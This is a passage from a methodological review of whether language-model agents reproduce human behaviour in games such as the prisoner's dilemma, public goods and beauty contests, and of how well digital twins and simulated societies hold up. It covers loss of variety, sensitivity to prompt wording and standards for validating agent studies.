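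Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared people with imaginary players who cooperated at random at the human average rate. They measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The random players were closer to the human distribution than the agents were on the uneven network with fixed neighbours (0.074 compared with 0.091) and on the lattice with changing neighbours (0.125 compared with 0.136). The agents were closer on the uneven network with changing neighbours (0.109 compared with 0.126). The random players were given the correct average, but a useful stand-in for people should still match the distribution more closely than they do.

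People and agents differed more clearly in their decision rules. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with one line for players who had just cooperated themselves and another for those who had defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. On the lattice, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction from people. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 0.40.

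### Adding players who choose at random

Some people in the original experiment may have had no stable strategy, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose at random. This brought the spread closer to the human spread in both conditions with changing neighbours, but moved it slightly further away on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. With fixed neighbours, the round-to-round changes also followed the human changes more closely, and the correlation between the two on the lattice rose from 0.28 to 0.47.

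The error in the lattice agents' decision rule after cooperating fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Some of this improvement may come from including random players in the average, since they cooperate half the time whatever their neighbours do. If the other agents still cooperated 29% of the time, random players would make about 30% of the choices that follow cooperation. That would pull the group's average response towards 50% cooperation even if no language model changed how it played.

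With the random players included, the lattice agents were about as far from the human distribution (0.081) as the imaginary players were (0.085). Random choice at the human average rate would produce less than half of the human standard deviation. These figures do not support Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' conclusion that chance variation can largely explain the differences between people on the lattice.

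### Fixed and changing partners

An average can also hide a response in the wrong direction. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open-source models with people who played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed, as one would expect if they cooperated partly to build a relationship.

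Most of the models cooperated at about the same rate with fixed and changing partners. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi's rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. Averaged over both conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people 42%, so pooling the results would make Phi look like an excellent match. The comparison is rough because each model in the changing-partner condition played against an agent with no memory.

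A group of agents can also lack a whole type of player. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified agents in a game about how much of a resource to extract. Between 92% and 100% of the agents from each of three model families belonged to the same cooperative type, and none was a free rider. For 141 of the 540 agents, heavy extraction was the only way to stay solvent and would have harmed nobody else, but none of them followed a plan of maximum extraction. The human data came from a different game, so the paper compares agents with humans only in general terms. Still, the absence of free riders matters for any simulation of a common resource, because free riding is often what the researcher wants to study.

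### How close is close enough?

Researchers also need a rule for deciding when two averages match. An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a difference, and in a small or noisy study it may find none even when the difference is large. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin in advance, starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than that, and must show that the true difference lies within the margin.

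Bin Tareaf used this test in SILICA. For first-round contributions in the public goods game, the human anchor was 0.50 of the endowment and the margin was 0.10. Qwen2.5-14B contributed 0.57 on average over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference of 0.07 has a 90% confidence interval of about 0.064 to 0.076. This is within the margin, so the model counts as a match, although an ordinary test would find a highly significant difference.

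If the same average had come from ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.19. That goes beyond the margin, so the model would fail, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

Eight of the eleven models with enough data passed in the first round. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, contributed 0.40, at the edge of the margin. The test concerns only averages. Qwen3-14B matched the anchor exactly because its groups contributed half in every run. They still contributed half in round ten, when people contribute about 0.15.

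No model passed in the last round. Seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the beginning, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, going from 0.15 to 0, and its starting contribution was already as low as people's typically are at the end.

A much simpler program that followed a conditional-cooperation rule from a 2001 human study did better, with contributions falling from 0.48 to 0.07. Contributions can fall this far even if players give only slightly less than the others each round. If everyone gives 81% of the previous round's average, 0.48 becomes 0.39 in round two, 0.31 in round three and 0.07 in round ten. But how well a simple rule performs depends on the game. Another program, which learned to repeat actions that had been rewarded, showed almost no decline in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 42% of the time, within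 the human range of 20% to 50% that no language model reached.

The option to punish kept contributions up among people, but it significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment. Contributions generally fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

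### One level of reasoning

Level-k reasoning can describe the mixture of people behind an average. In the beauty contest, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, level-0 players guess without any strategy and average 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. If 40% of a group guess 50, 30% guess 33 and 30% guess 22, their average is about 37, similar to that of people playing for the first time, although nobody guessed 37.

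Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether agents show such a mixture, using six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, and varying settings such as the temperature and prompt wording. At each size, the guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while human guesses were spread over several. Raising the temperature scattered the guesses more widely around the same level but did not add players who reasoned at other levels.

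Teo argues that larger models reason at a higher level. In the beauty contest, the models follow this order only if two of the six are left out, and the remaining four would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. One of the two exceptions is the largest model, which guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, which a player reaches by twice ruling out targets that are too high, not by starting at 50 and repeatedly taking two-thirds.

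The public goods results support Teo's argument better. When Teo told agents how much the others had contributed on average, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. Smaller models responded less.

Yet agents of every size did not reproduce the human decline in contributions over ten rounds. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on average. Teo concludes that an agent retrieves one level of reasoning for a type of game and keeps using it, without updating what it expects of the other players.

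Steady contributions do not prove that players ignore one another. Suppose every player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the previous round's average. If that average is 10, everyone gives 4 + 6 = 10 again, so contributions stay the same even though the players are responding to each other. Researchers could distinguish such players from ones that ignore the others by adding two programmed free riders and checking whether the original players' contributions fall.

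Teo also found that the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it distinguished between the two kinds of game. However, when the prompt identified the last round, the model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature. This may not apply to larger models, since Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether in the last round of Affonso's games.

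Teo's agents also punished players who had contributed. This discourages giving and may help explain why punishment backfired in SILICA.

### The 11–20 game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* describes a similar concentration in the 11–20 game. The researchers ran eight models from 2023 and 2024 a thousand times each. Most of the advanced models chose 19 or 20 almost every time, whereas students favoured 17 or 18. GPT-3.5 didn't match human play either, because it spread its choices over every level, more widely than people did.

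Two variants of the game test whether language models respond to rule changes as people do. In the first, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but the share of students who asked for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. In the second, a player who asks for less than 20 always receives 17 shekels plus any bonus. The paper reports that people's choices did not change significantly in this variant, but the original figures show that requests for 19 rose from 12% to 40%, too large a rise to attribute to chance. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices in either variant.

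Of the methods the researchers tried, only fine-tuning GPT-4o on the human results reproduced the human distribution, and they regard this as mimicry. Centaur failed to reproduce it, despite being trained on human choices.

*General Social Agents* argues that researchers can supply the missing mixture. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of games. In the mixture that best matched the original students' choices, about 47% of the agents were instructed to vary between one, two and three steps of reasoning, and 34% to vary between zero and five. Most of the others picked low numbers at random or took the safest option. The same mixture predicted the distributions in both variants much better than GPT-4o without special instructions did.

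The researchers then drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 new ones and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the unprompted model did, and 1.38 times the probability that the equilibrium did. This is strong evidence that agents can predict how a population will choose in unfamiliar games if human data are used to set the mixture.

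Agreement in averages is not evidence about individuals. When each person plays only once, the same data could come from a group of fixed one-step and three-step thinkers or from a group in which everyone varies. Likewise, after one round, the coin-tossers in the opening example would look the same as the group in which half always cooperate. Most of the agents were prompted to vary, but the people they represent may or may not do so.

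### Digital twins

A digital twin is an agent built to answer as one particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for making digital twins. It contains answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, thinking, economic preferences and background. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and gave the same questions to their twins. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

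| Prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Without any personal information, the model achieved 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. Adding the hundreds of answers about personality and preferences to demographics made no significant difference to accuracy.

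The extra answers did help the twins distinguish between people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate how little control they feel they have, one choosing 2 and the other 4. With demographics alone, the model might answer 3 for both. With the extra answers, it might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the two people are now in the right order. A company could use such a ranking to identify which customers are more interested in a product, but with a correlation of only 0.20, the ranking would often put people in the wrong order.

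The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed by 0.25 from those of the person it represented, but by 0.13 from those of the model given just that person's demographics. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, a model fine-tuned on the dataset and twins based on Centaur. The best correlation was 0.23, from the original model at temperature zero.

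People are hard to predict from this information by any method. Even a conventional machine-learning program given the same personal data and trained on 650 other people's answers to the question being predicted had a correlation below 0.29. The twins did about as well as that program did when trained on 180 people's answers, which makes them useful when a researcher has no answers. But a twin may give plausible answers and still predict the particular person poorly.

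### Groups that become stereotypes

The loss of variety is more serious when researchers use agents to represent a social group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They asked open questions, such as ones about immigration or what it is like to be a woman in America. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of people in the group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three.

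Some answers also sounded like an outsider's idea of the group. Responding as a person with impaired vision, one model began its answer about immigration by saying that it could not see the border. The researchers had also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. On questions where identity mattered, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were closer to these imitations more often than to group members' own answers.

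Raising the temperature still left GPT-4's answers less varied than people's on three of four measures, and at a temperature of 1.4 the model became incoherent. Giving the model a name typical of the group, instead of a label such as "Black man", brought its answers closer to those of Black participants in most cases, but a difference remained.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the usual training measure also penalises a model for being too sure of the most common answer. The flattening may therefore come from later training on examples of good answers.

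Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, offers evidence for this from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of respondents from twelve countries and divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the people's. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as the people's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, so its answers varied too much. After the model was trained on requests and good answers, its ratio fell to 0.59, while its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

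### Can fine-tuning restore the variety?

Fine-tuning on human answers should help if assistant training caused the loss. Kolluri and colleagues found that such fine-tuning brought predictions closer to human distributions in new studies. When their training data included some conditions of an experiment, predictions for the remaining conditions improved by 71%.

In Ziaei's study, fine-tuning on survey answers also improved accuracy but reduced the spread of answers further. The most accurate model predicted 57.9% of answers correctly and kept half of the human spread overall. For Nigeria it kept only 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries in the sample. Giving everyone their country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, so a researcher who judged methods by accuracy would prefer one that removed all variation within each country.

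These findings are compatible with those of Kolluri and colleagues, because a model's distribution of answers can move closer to the human one while becoming narrower. If people's answers average 4 and a model's average 2, raising the model's average to 4 may improve the match more than losing spread worsens it. In Ziaei's study, the distance between the human and model distributions fell from 0.69 to 0.55 after fine-tuning, though the base model was still slightly closer, at 0.52.

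The fine-tuning method also affects the spread of answers. Training a smaller model directly on people's answers reduced its spread only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, while training it to prefer one answer over another reduced the spread to 0.62. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the most accurate model's answers, because it had come to assign nearly all the probability to a single answer each time. Mixing in answers from a less heavily trained model recovered some of the spread, but the spread for Nigeria was still only 36% of the human level.

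### Can better descriptions restore it?

Demographic descriptions do not seem to be enough to make agents answer like people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave agents the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 real participants. The agents' answers moved closer to people's, but they still did much worse than people when the task was to give a different answer from a partner.

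Personas based on how people make decisions are more promising. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) used 21 measures of people's economic behaviour as personas. These made agents more like people in the ultimatum game, mainly when responding to offers rather than making them.

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a much larger scale, with 78,657 people and ten roles in economic games. Each prompt gave an agent scores from 1 to 5 on up to five traits, such as altruism or risk aversion. The researchers then calculated how many agents of each type were needed to match the human choices in each game. Without trait scores, the model made the same one or two choices almost every time. When the prompts included scores for risk aversion, strategic sophistication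 and trust, its choices largely overlapped with people's in most games.

This shows that prompts can produce nearly the full range of human choices. But the researchers fitted the proportions to the human data separately for each game, so this result is not evidence that the model could match how common each choice is without that fitting.

For each of 1,734 people, they then looked for a single type that fitted the person's choices in all the games that person had played. For 448 people, about a quarter, no type's choices were on average within 10% of the range of possible choices from the person's own. The researchers also tried to predict each person's choice in one game from their type in the others. At best, the average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning program trained on other people's choices in the same game. Using a randomly drawn person's choice as the prediction gave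 an error 1.43 times the program's.

A random person's choice is an easy comparison to beat. If choices followed a bell curve, guessing the middle choice for everyone would have about 30% less error than using a random person's choice. That would bring the error to roughly 1.01, which is better than the traits did. The choices in these games do not follow a bell curve, so the true error could be higher. But guessing the average for everyone did as well as the interview-based agents of Park and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues would need to beat such a guess to show that an agent's traits describe a particular person.

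## Whether results survive a change of wording, model or run

A match with human behaviour is of little use if it disappears when the order of the options changes. Researchers check for this with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to wording, layout or settings.

Some perturbations, such as swapping the order of two options or turning a persona into a bulleted list, add no information to the prompt. Others change its content, for example by adding a selfish persona, a moral description of the choices or an instruction to reason step by step.

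A researcher can defend sensitivity to content, because people also respond to framing, and someone told to play selfishly ought to play differently. The test is then whether agents shift as people do. This defence does not cover a large shift after a change that adds no content, because the agent's goals and knowledge of the game are the same as before. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) notes that people show some order effects, so an agent could in principle reproduce one, but researchers would have to show that people shift in the same direction and by a similar amount.

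### SILICA's audit

Bin Tareaf made both kinds of change in SILICA, one at a time, usually with ten runs per change and thirty of the standard version. Changes of content shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and uninformative changes did so in 8 of 71. These counts exclude comparisons where every run gave the same result before and after, so both shares overstate how often a change mattered.

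Some of the shifts were very large:

| Change | Model | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the two actions swapped | Qwen3-14B | Cooperation | 85% | 27% |
| Order of the two actions swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Cooperation | 94% | 54% |
| Persona shown as a table | Phi-3 | Runs that formed a convention | 90% | 0% |
| Selfish persona | Gemma-2 | Cooperation | 100% | 0% |
| Selfish persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Runs that formed a convention | 0% | 100% |
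| Instruction to reason step by step | Qwen3-8B | Cooperation | 100% | 1% |

Qwen3-14B mostly cooperates with one order of actions and mostly defects with the other. Its average cooperation rate across the two orders is 56%, which doesn't reflect its behaviour under either one.

The naming-game result for Llama 3.1 8B shows that failures, like successes, can depend on the wording of the prompt. A researcher who had tried only the standard prompt would have concluded that this model cannot form conventions. Because matches earn points, an agent told to pursue its own interests has a reason to coordinate. This may be part of why the larger Llama 3.1 model formed conventions so readily in the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, whose prompt told players to maximise their own points.

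Convention formation was still the most robust result in SILICA. Seven models kept forming conventions under at least 80% of the changes of each kind. These models came from three families, the minimum Bin Tareaf required.

SILICA covered only small models, so the audit cannot show how sensitive frontier models are.

### The layout of a persona

The nearest equivalent for commercial models is narrower. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested four models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The persona was a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote it as two sentences, as a bulleted list and as a table. These are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other:

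| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences to list | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
| Sentences to table | −1 | −14 | −36 | −8 |
| List to table | +74 | +63 | 0 | −6 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the sentences and 23% with the list. But they differed slightly in wording as well as layout. The list had a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", while the sentences mentioned "staying competitive" only in passing. The list and the table had almost the same phrases, so the last row is the cleanest test of layout. It shows a huge effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's cooperation was the same with the list and the table, so its 36-point drop may come from the wording.

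Ye and colleagues argue that interaction can amplify such effects. Replacing the sentences with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played four simple programs, and by 75 points when it played a copy of itself. Their argument is plausible because two agents that respond to each other can turn one early defection into many.

However, results for the table persona suggest that the comparison is confounded. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports GPT-5.2's scores against a program that always cooperates. The model earned 2 points a round more with the table persona than with the sentences. This is the largest possible difference, since defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must have defected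 in practically every round, including the first. With a copy of itself, it cooperated about 97% of the time. No agent has seen its opponent move before round one, so the prompts in the two settings probably differed in some other way, which could account for part of the apparent amplification.

The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When the researchers rewrote the bulleted personas as prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time. But they interacted more with agents who disagreed with them, which lowered a measure of like-minded contact by 0.19 (its maximum is 1). The drop was much smaller in Gemini, and the other two models showed no significant change. The rewrite also expressed each agent's opinion in words instead of as a number with a key, so again it changed more than the layout.

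### Framing, language and settings

In the prisoner's dilemma, describing the two choices as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. It changed Claude's and DeepSeek's cooperation by less than 3 points, and Gemini's 9-point drop was not significant. Changing the layout of the game's history shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no significant effect on the other models.

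Ye and colleagues classify framing as a change of presentation because the payoffs stay the same. Bin Tareaf classifies it as a change of content. This seems the better choice, since a word like "exploit" carries a moral judgement that "defect" mostly lacks.

Translating a game also leaves its payoffs unchanged. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports on 4,320 negotiation games. In one game, agents traded more in every Indic language tested than in English. In a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% in both English and Vietnamese but collapsed faster in Vietnamese.

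The effect of language can also depend on the model. According to *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), letting agents communicate made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English experiments, but less so in Vietnamese. It made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

A difference between languages could be realistic, since human play varies between countries. To show that it is, researchers would need to compare the Vietnamese agents with Vietnamese-speaking people. Without that comparison, the faster collapse could equally come from the translation or from a shortage of Vietnamese training text.

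Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training stage and framing. In the public goods game, first contributions varied more at higher temperatures and were larger from instruction-tuned models than from base models. Small models contributed more under a competitive framing than under a cooperative one, while larger models contributed less. These opposite effects offset each other, so framing seemed to have no effect overall.

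Researchers often save memory by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely, which can change its behavior. Lower precision had no average effect on contributions in Teo's data. In the beauty contest, however, the 3-billion-parameter model's average guess was 0.91 when stored at four bits per number, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. A researcher who tested only the four-bit version would have concluded that the model plays almost exactly the equilibrium of 0.

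### When the options are equivalent

Foster's experiment covers newer models and suggests when order matters most. It used a form of matching pennies, a game in which one player gains when the two players' choices match and the other gains when they differ. In the simplest version, the first player's prize is the same for a match on either action, so the payoffs favour neither.

Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each picked the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each action's overall share was near 50%, the same as if a group of people had tossed coins. Varying the order therefore protects an average from bias, but it can also make a fixed habit look like random choice.

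When Foster quadrupled the prize for matching on one action, these three models and three open-weight ones chose that action at least 95% of the time. In the original human experiment, 96% of people chose it. The models had mostly used order to break ties. This is reassuring for games with strong incentives, but the options in a naming game are equivalent by design, so a tendency to pick the first one can determine the outcome.

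Labels can have a similar effect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured the action called A, even when it came second. Having the models state their beliefs about the opponent's strategy largely removed this bias.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how non-binding messages affect play in four games. In all four, the cooperative action was labelled A and listed first. The researchers did not swap the labels or the order in the main experiment, and they call this an unresolved question. A constant preference for A could inflate cooperation rates both with and without messages, but it would not by itself create a difference between the two conditions.

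### What the original studies checked

Several earlier studies guarded against these problems. Akata and colleagues left out small models that nearly always chose the first option. Affonso labelled the actions with randomly assigned letters.

Ashery and colleagues' main results held when they shuffled the names, rewrote the prompt as a narrative and as bullet points, replaced the letters with random strings, and varied the number of agents.

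Most of these extra checks used only Llama 3. The temperature stayed at 0.5 and the scoring never changed. All three versions of the prompt described a single partner and told players to maximise their own points.

Populations still agreed and tended to favour one option, but how strongly they favoured it and how large a minority was needed to overturn it depended on the names and the model.

Human experiments are sensitive to such choices too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that other fields have developed routine ways of checking for it, while agent studies still need their own. Prompts also require unusually many small choices, and it is hard to predict which ones will matter.

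### A thousand runs of one model

If a model cooperates in 600 of 1,000 runs of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, its estimated cooperation rate is 60%. The standard error, which measures how far that estimate is likely to be from the true rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015, so the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 63%.

The 1,000 runs all come from one model, so the interval describes only that model with that prompt. Repeating the run is more like asking one person the same question 1,000 times than having 1,000 randomly chosen people each play once, which would give an interval for the population they came from.

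How little this reveals about other models depends on how much models differ. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 490 stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The share of choices that were best for both sides combined ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus, with a standard deviation between models of 32 points. When the researchers repeated the test on a sample of the stories, the standard deviation between runs of the same model was at most 8 points.

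If models differ that much in the simpler game too, and the 1,000 runs are split among M models, the standard error of an estimate for models in general is roughly √(0.32² ÷ M + 0.24 ÷ 1,000).

| How the 1,000 runs are divided | Standard error for each model | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1,000 runs | 1.5 points | 32 points |
| 10 models, 100 runs each | 5 points | 10 points |
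| 20 models, 50 runs each | 7 points | 7 points |

Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because they assume the models are a random sample, when many come from the same few developers and were trained on similar text. A company that plans to use one model needs only the middle column, and running that model 1,000 times is useful for that purpose.

Running the same prompt more times can also add very little. For 65 of the 72 versions of the first player's prompt in Foster's games with unequal prizes, the open-weight model Gemma 4 gave the same answer in all 40 replies, so one reply to each version would have shown almost as much. Repeating a whole simulated world on one model also doesn't show whether a result holds on others. Some results that held across the ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues disappeared on another model.

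### Models that nobody can test again

Researchers can also lose access to closed models when developers withdraw them. Cobben and colleagues could not estimate run-to-run variation for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro because the developers withdrew both models before the tests could be repeated. Both were among the three models that made the fewest mutually beneficial choices in the prisoner's dilemma stories. Gemini 3 Pro was also the model whose cooperation fell to zero in the last round of Affonso's games, so other researchers can no longer check that result on the same model.

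Once a model is withdrawn, only its published outputs remain. Researchers could test its successor, but a different result would be hard to interpret. The original finding might have been wrong, or the behaviour might have changed between models, as cooperation rates often do. Psychologists rarely retest the same people either, but they can recruit new participants from the same population.

Naming the exact model version helps while that version is available. Ashery and colleagues, for example, specify the 20 June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even then, outside researchers do not control everything. Foster notes that the developers of the three closed models do not disclose the weights or all the settings used to generate text, and supply only summaries of the models' reasoning.

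Open-weight models avoid most of this because anyone can keep a copy, which is why Bin Tareaf chose them. An exact replication would still need the same numerical precision, since the results from Teo's 3-billion-parameter model shifted considerably when only its precision changed. Researchers studying a closed model could also run the experiment on an open one, which would give later teams at least one result they can repeat exactly.

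## How an agent study can support a claim about people

A study of agents can be worthwhile even if the agents are unlike people. Ashery and colleagues, for example, make claims only about populations of language models. A claim about people needs further evidence. Researchers have proposed several standards for that evidence, which differ in how strong a claim they allow.

### How researchers have checked their simulations

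Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human social behaviour. About half included some objective comparison with evidence from outside the model, such as real social media posts or the results of human experiments. But 22 of the 35 (63%) relied mainly on subjective checks, including 15 (43%) that relied on them entirely. In a typical subjective check, paid raters judge whether a conversation between agents is believable, or the researchers themselves note that a pattern looks familiar. Some studies had a language model do the rating. Only one person classified the 35 studies, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

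Even objective evidence may not bear on a study's claim. For example, showing that agents' posts read like human ones does little to support a claim about how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share. Larooij and Törnberg therefore set three minimum requirements: the check must concern the outcome or mechanism the study examines, it must use human data, and the result must hold over several runs.

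Most of the studies reported a single run. Cost may be part of the reason. By Larooij and Törnberg's estimate, one run with 100 agents cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on GPT-4.1. Trying ten values of each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the larger figure as half a million dollars, which does not follow from their own prices.)

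### One outcome, many mechanisms

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In agent-based modelling, researchers give many simulated individuals simple rules and observe what the group does. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the city becomes segregated.

Schelling's model shows that household preferences are enough to cause segregation, but not that they caused it in any real city. Banks that refuse mortgages in certain neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern. To tell which cause was at work, researchers need to look at cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes, such as where families move when they can all get a mortgage.

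LLM agents make this problem harder because nobody can read a language model's rule from its billions of parameters, whereas anyone can read and change Schelling's. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that simulations with LLM agents are too complex to isolate a mechanism the way a simple model does, and too poorly checked to serve as evidence about the world. They suggest using such simulations in the early stages of developing a theory.

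### Six principles and five reruns

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations used to support claims about human society. The percentages come from its audit of 576 studies and exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to a summary written by the researcher | 93% |
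| Memory | Agents keep a record that changes as the simulation goes on | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the study is testing | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data, not just with a theoretical model | 36% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six. The figure for minimal control is the least certain because language models judged the prompts, and their verdicts varied widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% of the studies, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28%. Some models also flagged personality descriptions that human judges considered legitimate.

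The researchers then reran five published simulations after correcting the violations, and four of the five effects weakened. They chose studies that had public code and had violated at least one principle, so the results do not show how often a typical study would fail.

In a study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing opinions. In a rerun without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%, so much of the social behaviour came from the prompt. But the agents in the rerun may resemble people less. They checked claims against their general knowledge, and when the story concerned science, all of them rejected it within five rounds in nearly every run. The rerun did not test whether people would be as sceptical.

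Another study had found that agents arrange their friendships as balance theory predicts, for example by siding with a friend against that friend's enemy. Its prompts listed who liked whom. When agents instead had to infer this from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they had not misread the conversations. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically noticed the conflict and kept both friendships.

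In the third study, agents passed a message along a chain, and the message changed faster when the prompt did not tell them to be as accurate as possible. The researchers also report no difference between agents without instructions and agents told to be inaccurate. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated difference was large but very uncertain, and only an equivalence test could show that the two groups were alike.

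In the fourth study, on herd behaviour, agents changed their answers less often when they heard others' opinions in a discussion than when they read a tally of votes. The reduction was about as large as a fall from 40% to 30%.

The effect that survived was in a study of how social networks grow, where a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest even when newcomers could no longer see how many friends each agent had.

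To keep models from recognising the experiment, *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on old text. A model whose training text ends before 1950 cannot have read about experiments devised later. However, agents based on it might reflect the attitudes of that time, which would be a drawback in a study of people today.

### SILICA's three tiers

Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit robustness before they make scientific claims from simulations. Bin Tareaf turns this idea into a scale with three tiers, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

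1. An **exploratory** finding appears in the standard version of a game in at least one model.
2. A **robust** finding also keeps the same direction as the human result in at least 80% of the perturbations, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs favour the opposite behaviour.
3. A **transferable** finding also passes an equivalence test against the human anchor, and the agents' transcripts fit the mechanism seen in the human experiment.

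An exploratory finding can suggest a hypothesis to test on people. Almost every finding in SILICA was only exploratory. This includes the close match between agents' and people's first-round public goods contributions, because the agents' contributions did not fall in later rounds as people's do.

Only convention formation reached the second tier, and only narrowly. The three families were Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, but the first two are successive generations of Alibaba's models. If they count as one family, no result in SILICA qualifies as robust.

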